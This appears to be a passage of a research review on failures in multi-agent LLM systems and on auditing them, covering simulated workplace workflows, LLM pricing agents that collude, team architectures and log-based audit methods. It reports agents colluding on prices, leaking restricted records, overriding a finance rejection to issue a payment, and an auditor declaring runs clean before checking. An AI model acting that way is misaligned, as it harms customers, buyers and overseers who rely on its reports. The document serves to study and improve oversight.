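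In the outage test, a colleague blames an outside vendor for a payment system failure, although the logs show an internal change caused it. A reviewer can check the logs before publishing the official explanation. The discount test starts with a finance manager saying they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount. Other agents turn this remark into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and an email to the customer, although the pricing committee has never seen the request.

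In the delegation test, an employee's assistant asks a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security a planning question. The specialist can read a full record, but the employee is allowed to see only part of it. In the contract test, a coordinating agent chooses one of three reviewers by how capable and how fast they claim to be, and it cannot see how well each would do. Only the legal reviewer can look up the company policy that a crucial clause breaks.

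The researchers ran each workflow with ten models from seven companies. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and none came from Anthropic or Google.

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Permitted payments exceed the shared cap | 47 of 60 | 78% |
| Outage | Report gives the wrong cause after a powerful vice-president blames the vendor | 45 of 120 | 38% |
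| Discount | Email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 | 25% |
| Delegation | Restricted information reaches the employee | 70 of 90 | 78% |
| Contract | Contract goes to a reviewer without access to the policy | 149 of 240 | 62% |

No model was the safest in every workflow. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed restricted information in only one of nine runs, but sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 21 of 24.

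The researchers designed the workflows to bring the failures out, so these rates do not estimate how often real companies would have such problems. In the delegation test, the handoff left out the employee's permissions, and the specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust the assistant and answer completely. The specialist could have asked about the permissions but never did in 90 runs. Performance ratings reached the employee in 21 of the 30 human-resources runs, but a colleague's pay never did. This suggests that the specialists relied on their own judgment about what was private instead of checking.

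The compensation test also did not include a single-agent comparison. All 60 runs divided the customer's contacts among five roles, so the result does not show whether one agent handling every contact would have stayed within the cap.

### Incentives, authority and deadlines

Ma and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what makes the failures more likely. In the compensation test, agents exceeded the cap through permitted payments in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet their targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. Agents had reasons to pay even under mild pressure, because checking earlier payments used up most of the time allowed for some tickets and a large enough payment raised the customer's satisfaction score.

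Authority had a clearer effect. In the outage test, the same false claim came from one of four senders: a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. Reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 20.0% of runs when the vice-president made the claim and in 1.7% when the intern did.

The difference came mainly from reviewers who did not investigate. In 42 of the 480 runs across all four conditions, reviewers opened none of the relevant records. They reached the wrong conclusion in all 42 and publicly blamed the vendor in 37. In the other 438 runs, they blamed the vendor only twice. A smaller experiment tested the colleague's title and control over the reviewer separately. Control raised the error rate by 25 percentage points whether the colleague was a vice-president or an engineer, but the vice-president's title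 did not raise it. With only 48 runs, this is suggestive evidence that agents respond to consequences more than to rank.

Deadlines had the largest effect in the contract test, where the coordinating agent chose an unsuitable reviewer in 23 of 30 runs under a tight deadline and in 6 of 30 without one. In the discount test, removing time pressure reduced the number of misleading emails from 9 to 5, but the agents also sent fewer emails overall, 13 instead of 21, so the share that were misleading fell only from 43% to 38%.

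Telling agents to use the more cautious version when two records disagreed worked better, with 5 misleading emails out of 21. Adding fields for approval details to the customer record seems to have made things worse, with 12 out of 25. The researchers suspect that agents took a filled-in field as a sign that someone had completed the review, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the change had any effect.

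### Completed tasks that broke the rules

A task can count as completed even when the agents broke a rule while doing it. In the discount test, the agents sent the customer an email in 100 of the 150 runs, and 38 of those emails misstated the status of the discount. A company that counted sent emails would record all 100 as successes.

In the outage test, speed was a misleading measure of quality, because the fastest condition also produced the most wrong reports. In that condition, reviewers answered to the powerful vice-president. They finished in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 minutes in the other conditions, and missed the fewest deadlines (54% against 67–71%).

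Later steps sometimes stopped a failure before it did harm. In the discount test, information about the request became distorted in 96 runs, and in 60 of those the agents caught the problem before it reached the customer. In the contract test, a missed clause got through every later step to approval in only 6 of 240 runs. Final results alone don't show these near misses, but counting every internal error would overstate the harm.

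### Agreement at outsiders' expense

In the compensation test, no agent meant to help another at the company's expense. Reciprocal approval, one of the risks that Ma and colleagues did not test, comes closer to collusion. Suppose a procurement agent and a budget agent approve each other's requests after one quick check, but run five checks on requests from other departments. Ma and colleagues call this collusion if the mutual preference persists across many requests and nobody instructed the agents to show it. If both agents were equally careless with everyone, the problem would be weak control rather than collusion. A single approval isn't enough to tell which it is, so an overseer has to compare how the agents treat each other's requests with how they treat similar requests from others.

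Pricing experiments provide much more evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), LLM agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and an updated version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2.

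Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices, which were higher when the prompt repeated the goal of long-run profit than when it mentioned that a lower price might increase sales. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which shows that concern about a price war was at least part of the cause.

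*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the incentives with a simulated market of four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. At the competitive price of 1.33, where no seller would gain by changing its price alone, each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others then return to the competitive price, everyone earns 0.08, and after two rounds of this retaliation the seller that cut its price has lost more than it gained.

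Lee measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they obtained 79% of the extra profit, compared with 72% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% on a DeepSeek model. Sellers running on GPT-5 nano obtained none of it, but buyers did not benefit, because these sellers let prices drift above even the monopoly level. All four models were their providers' cheapest and ran with reasoning set to a minimum, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

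In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between sellers bring prices back down. They ran their agents on DeepSeek-R1 and called an agent "patient" if its prompt gave it a long time horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
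| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Buyers can be better off when sellers see less of each other's pricing. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices may not notice an undercut, so its threat to retaliate is weak. In the disclosure experiments with a buyer and a seller, by contrast, more information could help both sides find a deal.

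Differences between models do not reliably protect buyers. In the test by Keppo and colleagues, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so prices stayed almost as high as with identical models. Lee found a similar pattern in mixed markets. Gemini opened with the highest price and kept market prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. DeepSeek profited most. Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded, so a regulator who looked only for the seller that raised the price would miss the two that earned more.

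Some agents have gone further and proposed a common price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by the AI testing company Andon Labs about Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run vending businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested shared price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Sellers can also divide a market. Lee describes an earlier experiment with two firms run by LLMs and two products, in which each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, without the two exchanging messages.

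Such effects also occur outside simulations. Lee notes that the rise in German petrol margins appeared only where both stations in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software. Competition law generally requires an agreement for a violation, so it may not cover programs that only respond to each other's prices.

Telling agents not to collude does not seem to be enough to prevent collusion. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. A penalty for high prices, based on expected legal damages, brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that acted at random had an even stronger effect. According to Lee's summary of the experiments in *Institutional AI* (2026), a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

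### How errors grow under different architectures

When agents share a goal, contact between them can also prevent errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, planning and programming. Independent agents exchanged no messages, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Decentralised agents debated each other, while in centralised and hybrid teams a coordinator checked the other agents' work.

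| Architecture | Tasks completed | Reasoning turns | Error growth in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work errors caused, based on the amount of text in the traces. It does not mean that independent teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks rose to only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent level. On the averages in the table, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, while decentralised teams failed slightly less often than single agents.

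Teams in which the agents or a coordinator checked the agents' work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. This hardly increased the number of tasks completed overall, because every set-up had the same computing budget and teams used part of theirs for messages.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Decentralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 60.9%, since several agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. They lowered it from 56.8% to 33.2% in planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so newer models may gain less from a team or waste less effort on coordination.

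### Why interaction effects are hard to predict

Testing each agent alone does not test the whole system. In the compensation example, a tester could confirm that neither the support agent nor the billing agent ever pays more than 75. Both would pass every time, but these tests would not reveal the total of 120, which arises only when both agents serve the same customer.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues on these grounds that existing safety methods control how one model responds to one input, but not how several models behave together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together over many rounds, in the arrangement their owner plans to use. Both papers rely on argument, but they are supported by experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where safeguards on individual agents did not prevent group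 failures.

Testing every combination of models is rarely practical. With four models and four identical sellers, there are 35 combinations, of which Lee tested 11. The compensation test had six agents with different roles, including one that reviewed large payments. If each could run on any of ten models, there would be a million combinations. Ma and colleagues tested the ten in which all six agents used the same model.

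Another obstacle is that each agent sees only part of the work. In the discount test, only one agent read the finance manager's actual remark. In 94% of the summaries that the researchers could assess, this agent left out how tentative the remark was, and the agents that received those summaries had no way to find out.

Access to the missing information does not always solve the problem, however, because a running total is of little use to an agent that doesn't know the limit. In more than two thirds of the compensation runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment took the total over it could already see how much the customer had received. But that agent explicitly acknowledged the cap in only one of the 48 runs.

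Agents also respond to each other's responses, so small habits can have large effects. Suppose one seller always charges 1% more than its rival's last price, and another always matches its rival. Against a rival with a fixed price of 100, the first charges 101 and the second charges 100, which looks harmless. But if the two sellers take turns responding to each other, starting from 100, the price rises by 1% each time the first seller moves and reaches 164 after 50 of its moves. A short test, or a test against a fixed opponent, would not reveal the size of this increase.

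Results also depend on which models interact. In Lee's markets, sellers running on Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek settled on stable prices about as reliably when mixed as when all sellers ran on the same model, but two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. In the disclosure experiments, the results of identical agents did not predict the auction losses in mixed pairs.

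Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best architecture in 87% of the cases set aside for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and it did not reliably predict the success rate in a new kind of task. A developer could therefore use such a model to choose an architecture, but would still need to test the finished system to find out how often it fails.

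### Speed and human oversight

Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agent markets will operate at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and because the agents have many different owners, nobody may be able to see the whole market. The researchers expect users to want ever faster negotiation, much as competition sped up financial trading. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse often blamed on trading programs reacting to each other. To stop a similar crash from spreading, they suggest partly separating agent markets from the rest of the economy, for example with a special currency for agents.

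This argument relies on an analogy with trading programs that were much simpler than LLM agents. The measured 22.7% reduction in factual errors shows that more contact between agents does not always make a system less reliable. But that result comes from small teams with a shared goal, so it does not refute a forecast about large markets with competing owners. Successful coordination can also be harmful, as when sellers keep prices high together.

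Speed also matters less when software can enforce the rule. A payment program that adds up what a customer has already received would block the second payment of 60 however quickly the agents worked. When Ma and colleagues added a check of this kind, the agents stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. But someone must first realise that the total matters, which is easier with a written cap than with prices, because no fixed limit separates a fair price from a collusive one.

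## Studies of what can be audited after the fact

Suppose a supplier with 100 units sells them through two agents, and each agent promises 60 units to a different buyer. Each transcript looks sound, because the quantity is below 100 and the deal ends in a clear acceptance, but the agents have promised 120 units in total. In the compensation example, one company held the whole payment record, so a running total could block the second payment. Here, neither buyer has any reason to know about the other's deal. If the supplier has lost its records or won't share them, an investigator has to work from what the buyers kept.

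Each owner can see a smaller share of the conversations as the number of agents grows. A group of 100 agents has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, and the owner of one agent can see the conversations of at most 99 pairs, or 2%.

### Gaps in the records

Agents often keep their logs in separate databases. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that such logs don't record how one agent's decision led to another's. An investigator may find that one agent accepted an order and another booked a delivery, with nothing to link the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that directs the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent, but decentralised negotiation has no such operator.

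Records in the same format can still be hard to combine. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. One company might log a sale as "accepted" when its agent agrees to a price, while another might do so only when its warehouse has reserved the goods.

Logs can also be false or incomplete, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats as separate problems. A common protection against alteration is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a short code, or hash, calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. But a hash chain can't reveal a promise that the agent never logged. To find one, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. In a negotiation, the other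 side receives every message, so a buyer's log can expose a promise that is missing from the supplier's. The second log doesn't help if both sides want to leave the promise out, as colluding sellers would.

Many logs omit a message's recipient. Ma and colleagues examined 100 records from outside their own experiments, and every one contained at least one step with no explicit recipient. If a log entry contains only "You can have 60 units", an auditor who assumes that the message went to the next speaker may link the offer to the wrong buyer.

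The volume of records is another obstacle. The AI auditor that Ma and colleagues built read an average of about 304,000 tokens per record and took about seven minutes on each. At that rate, auditing one conversation for each of the 4,950 pairs would take 1.5 billion tokens and almost 600 hours, though many audits could run at once. Auditing each conversation separately would still miss the double promise. Adding up each supplier's promises takes far less computation, but it works only if the records include the supplier, the product and the quantity.

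### What a verdict requires

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a system must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the supplier.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the supplier's case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each promise, with its buyer, product and quantity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Whether the supplier withdrew the first promise before making the second |
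| Policy checkability | Can the auditor tell whether the agents complied? | A rule against promising more than the stock, and a record of the stock |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Which agent made each promise, and on whose instructions |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

An audit can fail because the logs omit a single detail. If they record every accepted order but no quantities, an auditor can't tell whether the supplier promised more than 100 units, however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues call compliance undecidable in such a case.

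Zhao applies the same idea to claims about many actions. Suppose the supplier claims that it never promised more than its stock in March. Two authentic acceptances of 60 units each and a stock record of 100 would contradict the claim, even if the rest of the month's records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the logs include every promise made that month. Without a contradiction or that evidence, the claim is undecidable.

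An agent's own log is also weak evidence of its authority. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person's approval for every document its agent emails to outsiders. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The email therefore broke the rule, although the user may well have wanted to send it. Similarly, a buyer's agent that pays 90 for an item can't use a note in its own log to prove that it had permission.

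### Recording actions and recovering lost ones

Nian and colleagues group the remedies by when they apply. Before deploying an agent, developers can scan its code for gaps ("detect"). While the agent runs, a program can check and record each action ("enforce"). Afterwards, an auditor can reconstruct events from whatever survives ("recover"). They argue that a system needs all three, because a scan can't show what an agent will do and an auditor can't restore details that nobody recorded.

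A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Because the findings are security flaws rather than missing records, they are only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit.

For the "enforce" stage, the researchers tested a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed entry to a hash-chained log. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The program identifies the agent that took an action more reliably than the chain of requests behind it. For example, it could show which agent promised the second 60 units,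 but perhaps not who told that agent the units were available.

When the logs are gone, an auditor may still be able to work out from the text which agent wrote which passage. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method in which each agent uses a secret key to bias its word choices toward a statistical pattern, which an auditor with the keys can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a separate test without any agent names, its agent-level score was only 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

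The method works only if every agent cooperates while the text is being written. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not the conversation behind them. For example, it could identify which agent wrote a line in a joint delivery plan, but it could not recover a promise that was never included in the plan. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three sets of evidence come from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

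### Agent identity across organisations

An audit that spans several companies also has to establish which company each agent belonged to. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation issue digital certificates to its own agents and accept those of its partners, with no central authority. A certificate ties an agent's cryptographic key to its organisation and role. An auditor could then tell that two selling agents belonged to the same supplier and add up their promises.

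Under this design, the receiving organisation also checks which model and tools the other agent is running, and compares a hash of its prompt with the approved version. A simulation of eight organisations tested 14 kinds of attack between two of them. The full set of checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84% and added about 0.17 milliseconds per request. The simulation ran inside a single program, so it did not test signatures travelling between real companies.

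A hash lets a business partner detect a changed prompt without reading it, which matters if the prompt contains the buyer's limit of 80. But a partner that knew the rest of the prompt could calculate the hash for every limit from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the prompt would prevent this. Even with perfect identification, a supplier with valid certificates can promise 120 units.

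### Audits that use only observable actions

A log of messages does not necessarily show what work remains or who has to do it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds this information with two linked graphs. One contains observable actions and their products, such as messages and tool results. The other contains the tasks, who has each one and its progress. A map between the graphs holds the evidence for every change.

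Suppose the supplier's agent marks "reserve 60 units for the second buyer" as done. The auditing program checks for a supporting action, such as a confirmation from the warehouse. If it finds none, it does not accept the task as done. Private prompts and hidden reasoning count as evidence only if they lead to something observable.

The program scores the state of the work as

quality = ½ × (justified share + well-assigned share).

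The justified share is the proportion of tasks whose recorded state has valid evidence. The well-assigned share is the proportion of tasks for which no other available agent would be clearly better than the assigned one. If three of four equally important tasks are justified and two are well assigned, the quality is ½ × (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.625.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 540 controlled simulations and 108 runs with a real LLM, each with three agents that shared a goal. The table gives the weighted share of required work that the agents got right.

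| Version | Controlled simulations | Real LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four alternatives with less information | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| Both graphs, observation only | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Both graphs, with feedback to the agents | 0.789 | 0.667 |

The gain came from using the record to correct the agents while they worked. A complete record without feedback did no better than the best of the simpler alternatives. The real LLM was Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it chose from a fixed set of options, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current agents. The method also assumes that agents do not act strategically, so it suits a team with a common goal better than a supplier that wants to hide its second promise.

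### From sequence to cause

Knowing the order of events is not enough to determine who caused what. The supplier's second promise took the total over 100, but withdrawing the first would also have kept it within the limit. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to work out responsibility in such cases. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier ones it acted on, and a shared record makes any later changes to them detectable.

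After something goes wrong, the method discards actions whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a promise that the supplier cancelled in time. Among the rest, it looks for minimal sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and checks them by running the events again without those actions. Each set has a degree of responsibility

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where |*X*| is the number of actions in the set and |*W*| is the number of other actions that the calculation must hold fixed. An agent receives the highest degree of any set that contains one of its actions.

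With two promises of 60, removing either is enough, so |*X*| is 1, |*W*| is 0, and each selling agent has a degree of 1. With three promises of 60 from three agents, removing one still leaves 120, so two must be removed, |*X*| is 2, and each agent has a degree of ½. The degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

Under the method, an agent is culpable only if it caused the outcome and broke a duty that its organisation had declared. For example, if only the second agent had a duty to check the remaining stock, only that agent can be culpable. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so a verdict means little unless the reader knows which duties were declared.

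The researchers tested the method on teams of LLM agents that solved mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier. The table shows how far each method's verdicts were from the true degrees of responsibility, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| LLM judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 |
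| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution across possible groups | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the combining agent were jointly responsible, so a judge that could name only one agent was bound to be partly wrong. The comparison also favours Audita because the "true" degrees of responsibility come from the same theory that Audita uses. Its lead over Shapley values was modest, and Shapley values did better with a smaller model.

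In 300 simulated accidents at a robot facility, none of which was anyone's fault, Audita blamed nobody, whereas the LLM judges named someone every time, even when the prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "none". The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

When the researchers tampered with the record, signatures protected it against forged entries. On an unsigned copy, forgeries shifted blame to an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, but on the signed record they changed nothing. Deleting entries did affect the signed record, but the method flagged each deletion and widened its estimate into a range that still contained the true value.

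The method depends on conditions that separate companies will find hard to meet. When 31% of the coordination was unrecorded, the method missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not shift that share to anyone else. Exact re-runs require fixed models and settings. Commercial models can change or vary between runs, so Du and Chen can offer only statistical checks for them. On 184 older logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of the method identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3–51.1% for the LLM judges.

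Computing time also doubles with each additional candidate cause. About eight candidates take one second, so at that rate twenty would take over an hour and thirty would take about seven weeks.

### AI auditors and the repairs they suggest

Ma and colleagues used an LLM agent to audit the complete record of each run against the organisation's rules. The agent had to cite the exact steps behind every finding. They tested it on 100 runs of their simulated workflows, and it reported a problem in all 44 runs that contained the failure the workflow was meant to bring out.

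It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. These problems may be real, because a run can avoid the planned failure and still go wrong in another way. In one run, an agent assured a customer that certain concessions were in place, although no record showed that anyone had made them. A second model reviewed the findings from these 33 runs and judged them all supported.

Requiring citations made the findings much easier to check. In 80 of the auditor's 81 findings, every citation led to a real step and an exact quotation. When the same model wrote its report as free text, this was true of only 42 of 87 findings. But a valid report does not prove that the auditor examined the run properly. Grok 4.20 filed valid reports on 97 of the 100 runs, yet flagged only 18 of the 44 planned failures. In its traces, it declared runs clean before its search results had arrived.

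The 100 outside records came from seven other agent systems. The auditor filed 29 findings on them, and all 95 pieces of evidence cited for those findings matched real steps and quotations. In one case, an agent said that a test could not run yet and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the software fixed.

The 29 findings show that the auditor can read other systems' logs and produce claims that a person can check, but not how accurate it is, because the researchers did not compare the findings with the labels that came with the records. Even that comparison would not have established its accuracy, because another LLM produced the labels. If, for example, 40 of the 100 records contained a real failure and 20 of the 29 findings were correct, the auditor would have missed half the failures and been wrong in almost a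 third of its findings, even if every citation led to a real quotation. Each record also had the whole team's messages in one place, which an investigator of the supplier's two deals would not have.

Ma and colleagues then used the findings to repair their workflows. A second agent changed the workflow, a third reviewed the change, and the researchers ran each of the five repaired workflows 20 times. The original failure recurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow.

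The evidence is stronger for some repairs than for others. In the compensation workflow, the model used for the new runs had exceeded the cap in 2 of 6 runs before the repair, and the new software check makes exceeding it much harder. In the outage workflow, the two related GPT models in the original test had never blamed the vendor in 24 runs under the powerful vice-president, so the fact that a third GPT model didn't do so after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

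A repair can also leave a related gap open. In some of the new compensation runs, the finance agent rejected a payment and another agent then issued it under its own authority. The total stayed below the cap, so the new check did not block it.

### Whether auditors need the agents' reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that an audit should rest on observable actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions.

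The supplier's case partly supports both sides. Messages and a stock record are enough to show that the agents promised 120 units, but not whether the second agent knew about the first promise. If its reasoning included "60 are already gone, but this buyer won't find out", the case would look like fraud instead of poor record-keeping. In the pricing experiments, the agents' reasoning also helped explain why they kept prices high.

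However, written reasoning is not a reliable account of why an agent acted. In the coordination experiments, for example, GPT-oss-120B's long justifications often had little to do with the option it chose. Innocent-looking reasoning would therefore not clear the supplier's agent. Observable records are better evidence of whether an agent followed rules about quantities, permissions or recipients, and reasoning is most useful for suggesting where to look next. Reasoning is also the riskiest part of the record for a negotiator to share, since it may contain the buyer's limit of 80.

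### The price of shared logs

A shared log can reveal a supplier's lowest acceptable price to buyers and its current prices to competitors. This is a stronger objection to keeping a log than the time needed to write it, since the checks by Nian and colleagues and by Nguyen and Husain typically added only milliseconds or less.

Nian and colleagues see privacy as a reason to design records better, not to do without them. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details and storing hashes instead of full text. But they concede that detailed logs can conflict with privacy laws that limit data collection, and that they have not established which protections leave enough detail for an audit. They list as an open problem how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the full record.

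When everyone knows the rule in advance, a narrow shared record may be enough. To expose the double promise, the buyers need to report only the supplier, product, delivery period and quantity, and can keep their prices and messages private. If each buyer split its quantity between two servers, as the buyer's limit of 80 was split in the earlier example, the servers could calculate the total of 120 without seeing either order.

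The drawback of a narrow record is that investigators can't use it to answer questions that nobody anticipated. If they later suspect suppliers of fixing prices, a list of quantities will not help them. Each owner could instead keep a full log and open it to an independent auditor only after a dispute. The auditor could then answer more questions, but the owners would have to preserve their logs and trust the auditor with their limits.

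Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, and an agent that sells ordinary goods may not count as high-risk.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is more specific about agents' audit records. It requires that the records be protected against unnoticed changes, though as a draft it creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the minimum fields it requires include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. The supplier could meet that minimum by recording that its agents had accepted two orders, without recording who the buyers were or that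 each was promised 60 units.
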